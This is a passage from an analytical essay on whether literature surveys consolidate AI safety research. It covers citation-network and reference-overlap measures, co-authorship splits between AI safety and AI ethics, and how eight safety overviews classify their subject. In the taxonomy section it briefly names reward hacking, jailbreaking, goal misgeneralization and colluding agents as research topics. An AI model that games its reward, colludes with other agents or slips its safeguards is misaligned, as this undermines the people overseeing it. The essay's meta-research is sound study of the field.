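| Comparison | Path length | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| With a sample of all other articles | −0.145 | −0.208 |
| With matched articles | −0.109 | −0.070 |

Matching removed about two-thirds of the apparent effect on clustering, so much of the loosening would probably have happened anyway. The remaining effects are statistically clear but small. If changes in path length follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.109 means that about 54% of the comparison areas tightened less than the average area with an Annual Review, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

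McMahan and McFarland found that the matched articles were either open reviews in other journals or broad overviews of a field. One was a systematic review of childhood predictors of adult obesity. The matched result therefore mostly measures the effect of an Annual Review beyond that of an ordinary review. It cannot show how a field with an ordinary review differs from one with no review.

Matching also cannot capture everything experts know. Clancy points out that two networks may look alike in the data even though people in the field can see important differences between them. For example, an editor may sense that three groups are about to merge and invite a review for that reason.

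As a check, McMahan and McFarland repeated their analysis without any later paper that cited the review, and the results were nearly identical. They conclude that reviews influence even researchers who do not cite them, which is possible because people often pick up references second-hand. The same result would also appear if the field was already changing and the review merely described the change.

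Clancy's ideal experiment would commission many reviews and publish a random half. Thompson and Hanley (2019) came closest to this when they had graduate students write 98 Wikipedia articles on chemistry and econometrics and published a random half. According to Clancy, papers cited in the published articles later received 91% more citations than those cited in the unpublished ones. An overview can therefore change what researchers cite. Most papers cited in an Annual Review lose citations instead, and the difference is probably that few researchers cite Wikipedia in place of the original papers. The experiment did not test whether clusters merge around a hub.

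### A shared canon without agreement

Even if reviews create hubs, the researchers who cite a hub may not agree with it. McMahan and McFarland's result is about which literature is central to a field, and it provides no evidence about whether researchers share definitions or open problems.

McMahan and McFarland also argue that reviews suppress many of a specialty's core discussions and conflicts. Specialists tend to argue over details within their own cluster, and the links within clusters weaken. A newcomer who starts from the hub may see a coherent subject and miss the disputes. They infer this from citation patterns, without reading how later papers treated the disputes, so the suppression is less well established than the change in the network.

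Readers outside research are especially likely to see only the simplified version that a review gives. Clancy reports that policy documents cite the average review 1.8 times as often as the average original article.

McMahan (2021), in *Does Research Being in a Review Article Cannibalize Your Citations?*, accepts that different reviewers would choose different works as hubs, and warns that their choices could reinforce existing barriers based on gender or race.

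### When reviews of one topic multiply

An Annual Review might be the main overview of its subject for years, so medicine offers better evidence on what happens when many reviews compete. Smyth and Cunningham recount that John Ioannidis warned in 2016 of the "mass production" of redundant reviews. The numbers of systematic reviews and of meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies statistically, had each grown more than 25-fold between 1991 and 2014. Researchers had repeated some meta-analyses more than 20 times.

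One extreme case is TENS, a pain treatment that passes a mild electric current through the skin. *Does TENS Reduce the Intensity of Acute and Chronic Pain?* appraises 169 reviews and 49 meta-analyses of the treatment and judges many of them unnecessary. It lists career pressure, the low cost of desk research and the growing number of journals as likely causes. All three would apply equally to surveys in computer science.

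*Insights into systematic reviews and meta-analyses* explains that reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same question by selecting different studies, outcomes, populations or statistical methods. It also cites a finding by Siontis and colleagues that 65% of overlapping meta-analyses on the same topic added no new outcomes. Readers can therefore face conflicting answers with little new information to help them choose.

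Trinquart and colleagues (2016) sorted 269 papers, including studies, guidelines and letters, by whether they supported the idea that eating less salt prevents heart disease, strokes and deaths. According to Consultant360's *Researchers with opposing views on salt intake are ignoring each other*, 54% supported it, 33% contradicted it and the rest were inconclusive. Papers on each side mostly cited others on the same side.

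Ten systematic reviews of research on salt drew on 48 original studies between them. *Science on Salt Is Polarized, Study Finds*, from Columbia Mailman School of Public Health, reports that if one review included a study, the chance that another did too was less than a third. For two lists of equal length, this would be a Jaccard similarity below 0.2. Some of the mismatch arises because a review cannot include studies that appeared after it. But the choice of studies directly influenced the reviews' conclusions, which also differed.

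More reviews also create more opportunities for error. *Assessment of Redundant Meta-Analyses on Catheter Ablation of Atrial Fibrillation* describes how Milton Packer checked 14 meta-analyses on a heart procedure and found numerous mistakes in how their authors had taken data from the original trials. *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews* adds that repetition wastes effort and could make people distrust reviews altogether.

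A second review is sometimes valuable, though. *PROTOCOL: When and how to replicate systematic reviews* gives the example of regular deworming for children, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had recommended. A Cochrane review found no important effect on key outcomes. Critics widely disputed this finding, but an independent review then confirmed it. The second review was useful because the question was contested and a different team could have reached a different answer.

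When reviews become very common, each may also lose influence. Smyth and Cunningham found that citations declined for systematic reviews and more steeply for meta-analyses, whose number grew 29-fold between 2000 and 2024. The median meta-analysis had 1.40 times the average citations for its field and year in 2000–2009, but only 0.81 times in 2015–2024. Narrative reviews kept their citation advantage, and their number grew only about fourfold.

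### Would the same thing happen in AI safety?

AI safety surveys are closer to the articles in McMahan and McFarland's comparison group than to Annual Reviews. Most are uninvited, and dozens may cover similar topics. The matched result suggests that such surveys reorganise a field less than an Annual Review does, but doesn't show whether they reorganise it at all. McMahan made a similar distinction among the rush of reviews during the Covid-19 pandemic in Times Higher Education's *Literature reviews ‘poach attention’ from original research* (2021). He expected many to shape the conversation, but thought that some might be little more than collections of links.

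The data are also a poor match for AI research. McMahan and McFarland used the Web of Science database, which they say leaves out conference proceedings. Much AI research appears in conferences and preprints, and a preprint survey can attract citations within weeks. Lin and colleagues worry that AI-generated surveys are cited simply because they are easy to find. If so, a paper could become a hub because an easily found survey featured it, even if no expert had judged it important.

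Rival surveys could also create several hubs. Suppose that, in the ten-paper example, a second survey builds its account around a paper from the first group. Its readers cite that paper with all the others, while readers of the first survey continue to use the tenth paper. In the combined network, the average path length falls from 2.53 to 1.62 and clustering falls from 0.50 to 0.30, so the field appears to have consolidated even though its members have learned two different versions of the subject.

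This outcome is less likely if surveys copy one another. Lin and colleagues found much more overlap in references among recent computer science surveys than there was among the salt reviews, so many surveys may promote the same works. Survey writers also often fail to say how their accounts relate to earlier ones. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) examined 57 surveys of methods for finding unusual data points. Only 14 explained what they added to previous surveys. Readers of the other 43 would have to work out for themselves whether a new set of categories corrected earlier ones, competed with them or only renamed them.

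Researchers could test whether a field has one canon or several by grouping later papers according to which survey they cite, then comparing the works that are central to each group. No known study has done this for AI safety.

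## Citation and co-authorship evidence from AI safety

Comparing reference lists is the quickest way to check whether surveys cite the same core papers. Lin and colleagues compared ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic and found that pairs shared about 60–70% of their references on average. When they compared surveys from different years, the overlap was below 40% before 2022 and above 60% afterwards, while two arbitrarily chosen surveys shared less than 1%.

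Ten surveys is a small sample, and Lin and colleagues do not name the topic, so nobody can repeat the count. If the topic had only 150 relevant papers, careful authors who had never read one another's work would still cite many of the same ones. It is also unclear how Lin and colleagues calculated the percentage for lists of different lengths. If a survey with 100 references shares 60 of them with a survey that has 200, the overlap is 60% of the first list and 30% of the second.

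A percentage of shared references also looks higher than the Jaccard similarity for the same pair. If two surveys each cite 100 papers and have 65 in common, they share 65% of their references, but together they cite 135 distinct papers, so J = 65/135, or 48%. Jaccard similarity also does not account for the length of the lists, as *Homophily and missing links in citation networks* (2015) points out. Two papers whose only reference is the same work score 1, and so do two surveys that cite the same 300 works, although the second match is far less likely to be an accident.

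### One score for many surveys

Medical researchers can measure overlap among more than two lists with the *corrected covered area* (CCA). They often write overviews, which combine several systematic reviews, and an overview can count the same trial three times if three of the reviews include it. Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014) introduced the CCA in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview* to measure this overlap.

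The calculation starts from a grid with one column for each review and one row for each distinct paper. A tick marks each paper that a review includes. If the grid has N ticks, r rows and c columns, then

CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

Subtracting r from the number of ticks removes each paper's first appearance and leaves only the repeats. Subtracting r from the number of cells makes the score run from 0, when no paper appears twice, to 1, when every review includes every paper. In an example from Pieper and colleagues, four reviews include 8, 6, 3 and 5 papers, for a total of 12 distinct papers. The score is (22 − 12)/(48 − 12) = 10/36, or 0.28.

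For two reviews, the CCA equals the Jaccard similarity. The two surveys with 65 shared references have 200 ticks and 135 rows, so the CCA is again 65/135.

The CCA can distinguish patterns of citation overlap that look the same when surveys are compared in pairs. Suppose ten surveys cite 100 papers each, and any two share about 65. All ten might cite the same 65 papers, plus 35 each that no other survey cites. Or they might draw on a pool of about 146 papers, each cited by six or seven surveys.

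| | Shared core | Common pool |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that any two surveys share | 65 | about 65 |
| Papers in all ten surveys | 65 | 0 |
| Papers in only one survey | 350 | 0 |
| Distinct papers | 415 | about 146 |
| CCA | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The shared-core pattern suggests that the field has an agreed canon and that survey authors also read independently beyond it. The common-pool pattern more likely means that the ten surveys drew on one limited source, although a very small field could also produce it. The 60–70% that Lin and colleagues found is compatible with both patterns.

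Pieper and colleagues call a CCA below 5% slight and one above 15% very high. The median across 60 medical overviews was 4%. These labels are too strict for AI surveys, which should cite the same founding work. Two surveys with 100 references each would exceed 15% if they shared 27.

One very long review can also hide a strong overlap among the others. If three reviews include the same five studies, the score is 1. Adding a fourth review with 50 studies that none of the others include lowers it to 0.06. AI surveys vary widely in length, and Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 900 papers. *eHealth and Web-Based Interventions for Informal Carers of People With Dementia* describes one safeguard, which is to draw up the full grid and calculate a separate score for the reviews that overlap most.

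### A canon or a copied list

Surveys may cite many of the same papers because the field has a shared canon, but also because their authors copied an earlier survey's references or got the same recommendations from a chatbot.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the chatbot explanation in *IdeaTaste*. They had AI agents write research proposals using a fixed collection of papers, then scored how varied the citations were. For proposals on machine learning systems, agents running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 3% when they knew only their general area and 14% when each had its own topic. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13% and 31%. The variety of citations depended heavily on both the model and the instructions. Proposals are not surveys, but an author who gives a chatbot only the name of a field is probably more likely to receive its standard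 list of papers.

The same study gives a baseline for ordinary papers. For each 2026 paper in four areas of AI, Zhong and colleagues found the other 2026 paper with the most similar references. The average Jaccard similarity was 16–21%, even though each paper had more than 1,000 possible partners. The recent surveys that Lin and colleagues compared scored above 50%. Surveys should overlap more than ordinary papers because they have longer reference lists and try to cover a whole topic, but nobody has established by how much.

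Survey authors were copying earlier surveys before chatbots existed. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* reports plagiarism in 13 general surveys, almost a quarter of those it examined. Three contained uncredited figures from the most cited survey in the field. Olteanu, Rossi and Yger used a language model to find the five most similar earlier papers for each survey, then compared the texts and figures themselves. Researchers could use the same method on AI safety surveys. Shared mistakes, such as citing the same nonexistent paper, would be especially strong evidence of copying, because people working independently are unlikely to make them.

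Overlap can also lead to double counting. Lunny, Pieper and colleagues (2021), in *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews*, warn that counting a study more than once gives it undue weight and makes a result look more precise than it is. Low overlap is not necessarily better. *The Factors That Contribute to Dysfunctional Behavior in Active Military Personnel* notes that it can result from poor searches, in which case each review has missed much of the literature.

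No known study has measured the overlap in references among AI safety surveys. Chen and colleagues compare their survey with earlier ones by scope, not by shared references. The nearest attempt is in explainable AI, which studies how to make a system's decisions understandable and which many people count as part of trustworthy AI. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) collected 14 surveys that together list 2,750 articles, counting repeats. The number of distinct articles is between 739, if the lists overlap as much as possible, and 2,750, if they don't overlap at all. The meta-survey does not give the actual number, though it notes that several of the surveys identified similar articles as significant.

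These limits put the CCA between 0 and (2,750 − 739)/(739 × 13), or 0.21. The maximum is low because the lists differ greatly in length. The true score could fall under any of the medical labels, from slight to very high.

Comparing the citations in AI safety surveys would not be difficult, since their reference lists are public. It would require merging the preprint and conference versions of each paper and leaving out papers that appeared after the oldest survey in the set. Without that cutoff, a survey from 2023 and one from 2026 would seem to disagree about work the first could not have cited.

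### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship records to study the possible split between AI safety and AI ethics more directly. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

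Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list. Of the papers, 44.6% were pure safety, 45.9% were pure ethics, and 9.5% were mixed. They labeled authors the same way, using the keywords from all of each author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller then built two networks. The author network links co-authors and includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. The paper network links papers that share an author. *Homophily*, the proportion of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1% in the author network and 71.2% in the paper network.

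They say the first figure means that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This can't be right, because 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. An exclusive safety author also can't have written a paper with an exclusive ethics author, since at least one of them would have been classified as mixed based on the paper's keywords. A network of only exclusive authors would therefore have a homophily of 100%.

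Mixed authors seem to have ended up on one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of the links involving a safety author join two safety authors, and that 68.2% of those involving an ethics author join two ethics authors. For each link between the sides, there must then be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Overall homophily would be

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

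This matches the published figure exactly and rules out a third group. The 83.1% therefore measures how often people who lean toward the same subject write together, and many of them publish on both.

The division is still substantial. Only 17% of links cross between safety and ethics, compared with about 49% if each side had the same number of links but partners were chosen at random.

Some of this gap comes from the labelling, though. The keywords in a joint paper count towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so each collaboration makes its authors look more alike. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this removes the resemblance created by shared papers along with any real preference for working with one's own side. A stricter test would compare each pair of co-authors using labels based only on papers they didn't write together.

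The paper network looks much less divided. Only 46.5% of the links that involve a safety paper lead to another safety paper, and the rest lead to an ethics paper with at least one author in common. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of authors who publish in both safety and ethics.

### Distance between the two groups

Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors, 21.5% of such pairs were connected. They conclude that the structure of the field impedes collaboration between the two sides.

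Their full results are less clear-cut. The table gives the share of pairs within each distance.

| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author can reach a larger share of safety authors than of other ethics authors. Ethics researchers are loosely connected even among themselves, so it is inaccurate to describe the two groups as close-knit camps with a gap between them. At seven steps, mixed pairs differ from the average for the two groups by only one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

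Roytburg and Miller also argue that communication between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors account for 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled among authors. For the top 5%, the two figures are even closer, at 88.1% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with safety or ethics. A few people have many co-authors, so the shortest path between almost any two groups is likely to run through them.

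The evidence that these bridges are fragile has a similar weakness. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so removing 100 should eliminate most or all of them. The share also fell to zero in the shuffled networks.

### A boundary drawn partly from surveys

Roytburg and Miller took many of their keywords from the headings and introductions of surveys, so the division they measured between safety and ethics partly reflects how survey writers had separated them. They tested the keywords on 75 safety papers and 75 ethics papers cited in the same surveys, and on 75 unrelated papers. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. They would probably find a smaller share of other safety and ethics papers, because surveys tend to cite papers that share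 their vocabulary.

The keywords also produced many false matches (41% for safety and 56% for ethics), so Roytburg and Miller added the language model as a second filter. They comment that ethics researchers seem to use terms in more varied ways than survey definitions allow. This is a small sign that surveys have not standardised the language of AI ethics.

Some of the keywords could sort papers by their terminology more than their content. "Trustworthy AI" is on the ethics list, while "AI robustness" is on the safety list. A paper on making models robust would count as pure safety, but adding "trustworthy AI" to its abstract would make it count as mixed.

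Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, because some were not peer-reviewed and others would have duplicated conference papers. This excludes much of the research in AI safety, where important work often appears first, or only, as a preprint or blog post. The requirement for two papers also excludes many newcomers, whom surveys are most likely to influence.

Two groups can also read, cite and build on each other's work without writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citation because people cite papers for many reasons. They acknowledge that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation, not a complete lack of shared ideas. Their result therefore can't show whether safety and ethics researchers agree on which work is central.

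### Shared problems with different meanings

Researchers who rarely write together may still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for shared problems in 3,550 papers. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They included preprints, so their sample covers much of the safety work missing from the co-authorship study.

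The choice of safety papers matters because academics and laboratories may emphasise different things. The earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), covered mainly peer-reviewed work and mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts. It found four clusters, the largest of which centred on people and society and included terms also common in AI ethics, such as trust and accountability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew most of their safety papers from laboratories and researchers named in earlier work, including a survey, so the boundary of the field again depends partly on earlier attempts to describe it.

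Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made separate, detailed lists of risks and remedies for AI safety and AI ethics. One of them then sorted every paper twice from its title and abstract, first using only the categories for the paper's own field and then using both sets. They treated an ethics paper that fit a safety category, or a safety paper that fit an ethics category, as evidence of a shared problem.

Researchers found seven kinds of risk that both AI ethics and AI safety study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and distributional shift. Both fields also try to learn human values and preferences, and use interpretability methods to examine how models work. Other subjects appear almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers cover the lack of ways to challenge automated decisions and the use of algorithms to manage workers. Safety papers cover AI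 agents that collude and malicious outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals.

AI ethics and AI safety often approach a shared problem differently. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, whereas safety researchers want explanations that help prevent the failure. On governance, ethics papers concentrate on liability, while safety papers often focus more on technical reliability. Some overlap will always appear if the categories are broad enough, but a solution for one field may be of little use to the other. Only one person sorted the papers, so we also can't tell how often someone else would have made the same choices.

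Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also report that safety and ethics papers have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the typical ethics paper. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the average similarity between safety and ethics papers from the same year.

The growing similarity between safety and ethics papers is the only trend in these studies that points towards convergence, but it is weak evidence of agreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that chatbots may be making scientific writing more uniform. Papers in the two fields would also become more similar if both fields shifted to studying language models, even if they disagreed about the risks. Comparing both sets with papers from an unrelated part of machine learning would help test this. If those papers had become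 equally similar, the trend would not be specific to safety and ethics.

The two studies of safety and ethics are compatible because separate teams can work on similar problems. Division is most likely to waste effort on these shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that fields which coexist without engaging can rediscover each other's ideas without citing them. Counting citations between papers on each shared problem would show how often this happens, but neither study did so.

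### A map that treats ethics as part of safety

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in the earlier study *AI safety*, treated AI ethics as one of three branches of AI safety, alongside technical research and policy. They put fairness in the technical branch. They searched three academic databases for 11 topics and adjusted the searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant.

Their data cover 1985 to 2019 and show rapid growth after 2015, with interpretability contributing the most. Policy research was negligible until 2018. But the search was very broad. The most common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms, and the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers than any other. Many of these papers probably described ordinary machine learning that happened to use understandable models.

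Juric and colleagues also show that surveys were common well before ChatGPT. They list 45, including nine on ethics and eight on interpretability, but only one each on safe exploration and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a running system). Their list of general surveys includes the research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, so they used "survey" loosely. Reviews made up 3.9% of the documents they found.

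| Study | How it defines the field | Where ethics belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Database searches for 11 topics | Within AI safety |
| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, many from surveys, and a language model | Separate, with some mixed papers |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Two ethics conferences; an earlier safety review, laboratories and individuals | Separate |

These studies don't show that one field split in two between 2019 and 2025. Juric and colleagues didn't test whether safety and ethics researchers worked together, and might have found a similar divide if they had. Measuring change would require applying the same definition to every year.

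### What the data leave out about surveys

None of these studies can show whether surveys caused the divisions or overlaps that the studies found. Co-authorship records show who wrote a paper, but not what those people had read. Roytburg and Miller also told their language model to discard surveys that made no new contribution to safety or ethics, so many surveys are missing from the network. They calculated homophily for 2020–2025 as a whole, so their results cannot show whether collaboration changed as the number of surveys grew.

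Yearly figures would help but would not be enough, because the spread of language models could also have changed who worked together. Comparing authors who cite a joint survey of safety and ethics with authors who don't would also be misleading, because those who cite one were probably already interested in both.

The problems that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified would allow a better comparison. Suppose a survey brings together safety and ethics research on unreliable benchmarks, while no comparable survey exists for distributional shift. If the survey helped connect the two fields, citations between them should then rise faster in work on benchmarks than in work on distributional shift, as long as the citation trends were similar before the survey.

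## Comparisons of taxonomies

Roytburg and Miller drew much of their boundary between safety and ethics from survey headings. This matters more because surveys divide the subject differently. Many of the categories in the eight overviews compared here, published between 2016 and 2026, are nevertheless easy to translate from one overview to another.

The eight overviews are two research agendas, five surveys of alignment or of language and other foundation models, and one survey of AI agents. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024), one of the five surveys, reviews company safety plans and government policy as well as technical research. The table lists the overviews by the year each first appeared.

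| Overview | Main basis of division | Top-level categories |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Cause of an accident | Wrong objective; objective too costly to check often; bad behaviour from the learning process |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Kind of protective work | Robustness; monitoring; alignment; systemic safety |
| Ji and colleagues | Stage in a cycle of training and checking | Learning from feedback; learning under distribution shift; assurance; governance |
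| Shi and colleagues | Kind of risk, plus related activities | Value misalignment; robustness to attack; misuse; autonomous AI risks; agent safety; interpretability; company roadmaps; governance |
| Chen and colleagues | System property and reach of the harm | Trustworthy AI; responsible AI; ecosystemic safe AI |
| Wang and colleagues | Stage of development | Data; pre-training; post-training; editing and unlearning; deployment; commercial applications |
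| Yang and colleagues | System property | Bias and fairness; alignment; security; privacy; hallucination; uncertainty; distribution shift; explainability; detection of AI-generated content |
| *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | System property | Safety and robustness; alignment and oversight; transparency; privacy; regulatory compliance |

Dividing problems by cause shows engineers where to intervene. Amodei and colleagues trace reward hacking and side effects to a designer who wrote down the wrong objective. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective may be right but the system learns badly. But a scheme built on technical causes may miss other parts of a real failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with real cases to look for aspects that current frameworks neglect.

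Ji and colleagues classify research both by area of work and by objective. The four areas form a cycle in which "forward alignment" trains a system to meet certain requirements, and "backward alignment" tests and governs the system and revises the requirements for the next round. The four objectives are robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). Work in one area often serves several objectives, so the areas and objectives don't match one to one.

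Chen and colleagues try to unify the subject with a formal definition. Under it, a safe system never produces a prohibited output, written as Y ∩ Z = ∅, where Y is the set of outputs the system can produce and Z is the set of prohibited outputs. The system must also meet certain requirements while it runs, such as explaining its decisions. Each of the three layers specifies Z and the requirements differently. Almost any view of safety fits this formula, so people who accept it can still disagree completely about what belongs in Z.

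### Four problems in eight schemes

Comparing where the taxonomies place particular problems is more informative than comparing their headings. Four useful examples are reward hacking, jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards), hallucination (a model presenting false information as fact), and social bias. Italics mark placements inferred from a category's definition or description.

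| Overview | Reward hacking | Jailbreaking | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Wrong objective | *Out of scope, as security* | *Distributional shift* | Out of scope |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Alignment | *Robustness* | Monitoring | Out of scope |
| Ji and colleagues | Cause of misalignment | *Assurance* | Misaligned behaviour | *Learning from feedback* |
| Shi and colleagues | *Autonomous AI risks* | Robustness to attack | Interpretability | Value misalignment |
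| Chen and colleagues | *Ecosystemic safe AI* | Trustworthy AI | Trustworthy AI | Responsible AI |
| Wang and colleagues | *Post-training* | Deployment | *Several stages* | *Several stages* |
| Yang and colleagues | *Alignment* | *Security* | Own category | Own category |
| *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | Alignment | *Safety and robustness* | No category | Not among the listed failures |

Reward hacking has the most consistent position, fitting under a heading or subheading about alignment or misalignment in all seven schemes after 2016. However, four of those placements are inferences, so some of the agreement may come from whoever did the matching. Reward hacking also borders on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but diverges from the intended one elsewhere. Ji and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that produces harmful but detailed answers.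 If the people rating its answers rewarded detail, this is reward hacking. Otherwise, it looks like goal misgeneralization.

The placement of hallucination varies most across the taxonomies, and it can suggest a remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues treat hallucination as an obstacle to monitoring, because people cannot supervise a model that misrepresents what it knows. They propose tools to detect hallucination and training that rewards honesty. Chen and colleagues treat it as a failure to function correctly, a type of risk they consider relatively controllable through better data, model design and methods of generating text. Ji and colleagues group it with other untruthful output, some of which may be deliberate. Shi and colleagues give it a heading only under interpretability, as a problem that better understanding of a model's internal workings could reduce. A reader of only one of these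 overviews might not think to look for the other approaches.

Where a taxonomy places bias mainly shows how broadly its writers defined its scope. Amodei et al. and Hendrycks et al. leave fairness out but strongly support research on it. Hendrycks et al. also include fairness among the values that systems should learn, so work on teaching models fairness could still fit under alignment.

### Different names and different cuts

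Two categories differ only in name if they cover the same cases. "Proxy gaming" in Hendrycks and colleagues' agenda is close enough to reward hacking for most purposes. "Specification gaming" is a less exact match, because Ji and colleagues use it for a broader group of failures that includes reward hacking.

A category in one taxonomy sometimes contains several categories from another. Shi and colleagues put social bias, privacy, toxicity and ethics under value misalignment, while Yang and colleagues make bias and privacy separate top-level categories. It is still easy to match the two schemes, but the second makes bias and privacy look more prominent.

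Taxonomies are hardest to translate into one another when their categories partly overlap and neither taxonomy is a more detailed version of the other. For example, Wang and colleagues' data stage covers both poisoned training data and privacy leaks, which Chen and colleagues divide between trustworthy AI and responsible AI. Chen and colleagues' trustworthy AI category also includes jailbreaking, which Wang and colleagues place at the deployment stage.

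Schemes that sort the same work in different ways can be used together, just as a library can catalogue the same books by subject and by date. Shi and colleagues do this within some topics. For example, they classify bias as a kind of value misalignment, then group methods for reducing it by stage, from preparing the data to running the finished model. Problems arise when someone treats stages and properties as competing answers to the same question, or counts their different headings as disagreement.

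Shi and colleagues use eight top-level categories and Yang and colleagues use nine. The two sets have no names in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. Matching three pairs of near-synonyms (value misalignment with alignment, robustness to attack with security, and interpretability with explainability) raises it to 3/(8 + 9 − 3), or 0.21.

| Matching rule | Shared | Distinct | Jaccard similarity |
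|---|---|---|---|
| Identical names only | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Near-synonyms matched | 3 | 14 | 0.21 |
| Same, but without matching value misalignment to alignment | 2 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Same, but with value misalignment split into its four parts | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |

The match between value misalignment and alignment is doubtful because the first is a group of harms and the second is mostly a set of training methods. Rejecting this match lowers the score to 0.13. Splitting value misalignment into its four parts then gives two better matches, bias and privacy, and raises the score to 0.25, although what each survey covers stays the same throughout.

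The score is low under every rule, partly because the two surveys have different scopes. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out misuse and have no categories for company roadmaps or governance. Without those three categories, the synonym-matched score would be 3/11, or 0.27. Most of the remaining mismatch comes from topics that have their own chapter in one survey but share a chapter or are missing in the other.

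### How surveys compare themselves with rivals

Survey writers often compare their work with earlier surveys in a table with a row for each survey and a column for each topic. They choose the columns and rate every survey, including their own.

Wang and colleagues compare surveys in a table with six columns for stages of a model's life. Only their own survey has ticks in all six, but a 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues has ticks in five. It lacks only model editing, which means changing particular facts or behaviours in a trained model. Without that column, the two surveys would tie on stages, though only Wang and colleagues also cover agents. They describe theirs as, to their knowledge, the first safety survey to cover a model's entire life cycle. Shi and colleagues had already organised parts of their survey by stage, but the table does not include it.

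Chen and colleagues compare their survey with 11 others in a table whose columns are the three layers of their own framework. Seven of the 11 cover a single issue, such as hallucination or privacy leakage, so their rows inevitably have gaps. Only two of the 11 have a tick for the ecosystem layer, which Chen and colleagues describe as newly proposed.

Some of the ratings are also debatable. Chen and colleagues rate a systematic review of AI safety by Gyevnár and a co-author as covering trustworthy AI but not responsible AI, a layer that includes accountability. That review appears to be *AI Safety for Everyone*, whose largest cluster of terms included accountability. Chen and colleagues also define each layer as including the scope of the previous one, yet they rate a survey of misalignment as covering the ecosystem layer but neither of the other two.

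The two surveys of agents use more detailed ratings. The comparison table in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* allows partial credit, and one of its four columns is "release gating", or guidance on which tests a system should pass before release. None of the seven other papers in the table gets even partial credit for this. The survey gives itself full credit for covering several dimensions of trust, although it examines only two in depth and treats fairness, transparency and alignment as context.

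*Trustworthy Agentic AI* is more candid. It rates coverage on four levels, says the ratings are the authors' own assessments, and rates itself only partial on system architecture and agent evaluation. It also acknowledges that a rival has a more detailed taxonomy of attacks. Even so, it gives itself the top rating in six of eight columns and gives no rival more than two top ratings.

Survey writers can easily design a comparison table in which only their own survey has a tick in every column. For each rival survey, they can pick one topic that it omits and theirs covers, then use those topics as the columns. This takes at most one column per rival, and a single column is enough if no rival covers its topic.

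Survey writers need their work to look new, which encourages them to create new categories. Those who reuse another survey's scheme have to show that they covered the same topics better, which is hard to fit in a table. A new category is easier to show there because earlier surveys usually lack it. For example, a survey by Cui and colleagues divides a language-model system into input, model, tools and output. Shi and colleagues say this division is not enough to cover all safety issues, partly because Cui and colleagues omit robustness to attack. But many attacks enter through the input, so the existing scheme could have included them.

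These tables can help readers find a suitable survey, but they are poor evidence of how well a field's surveys cover it, even though the writers may have rated every row in good faith. Fairer ratings would require someone else to choose the columns and recruit raters with no stake in any of the surveys.

### The AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, come closer to this by applying the same categories to many frameworks. They looked for any document that proposes a general classification of AI risks, whether or not it is a survey. In April 2024 they searched the Scopus database and seven preprint servers. They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 records.

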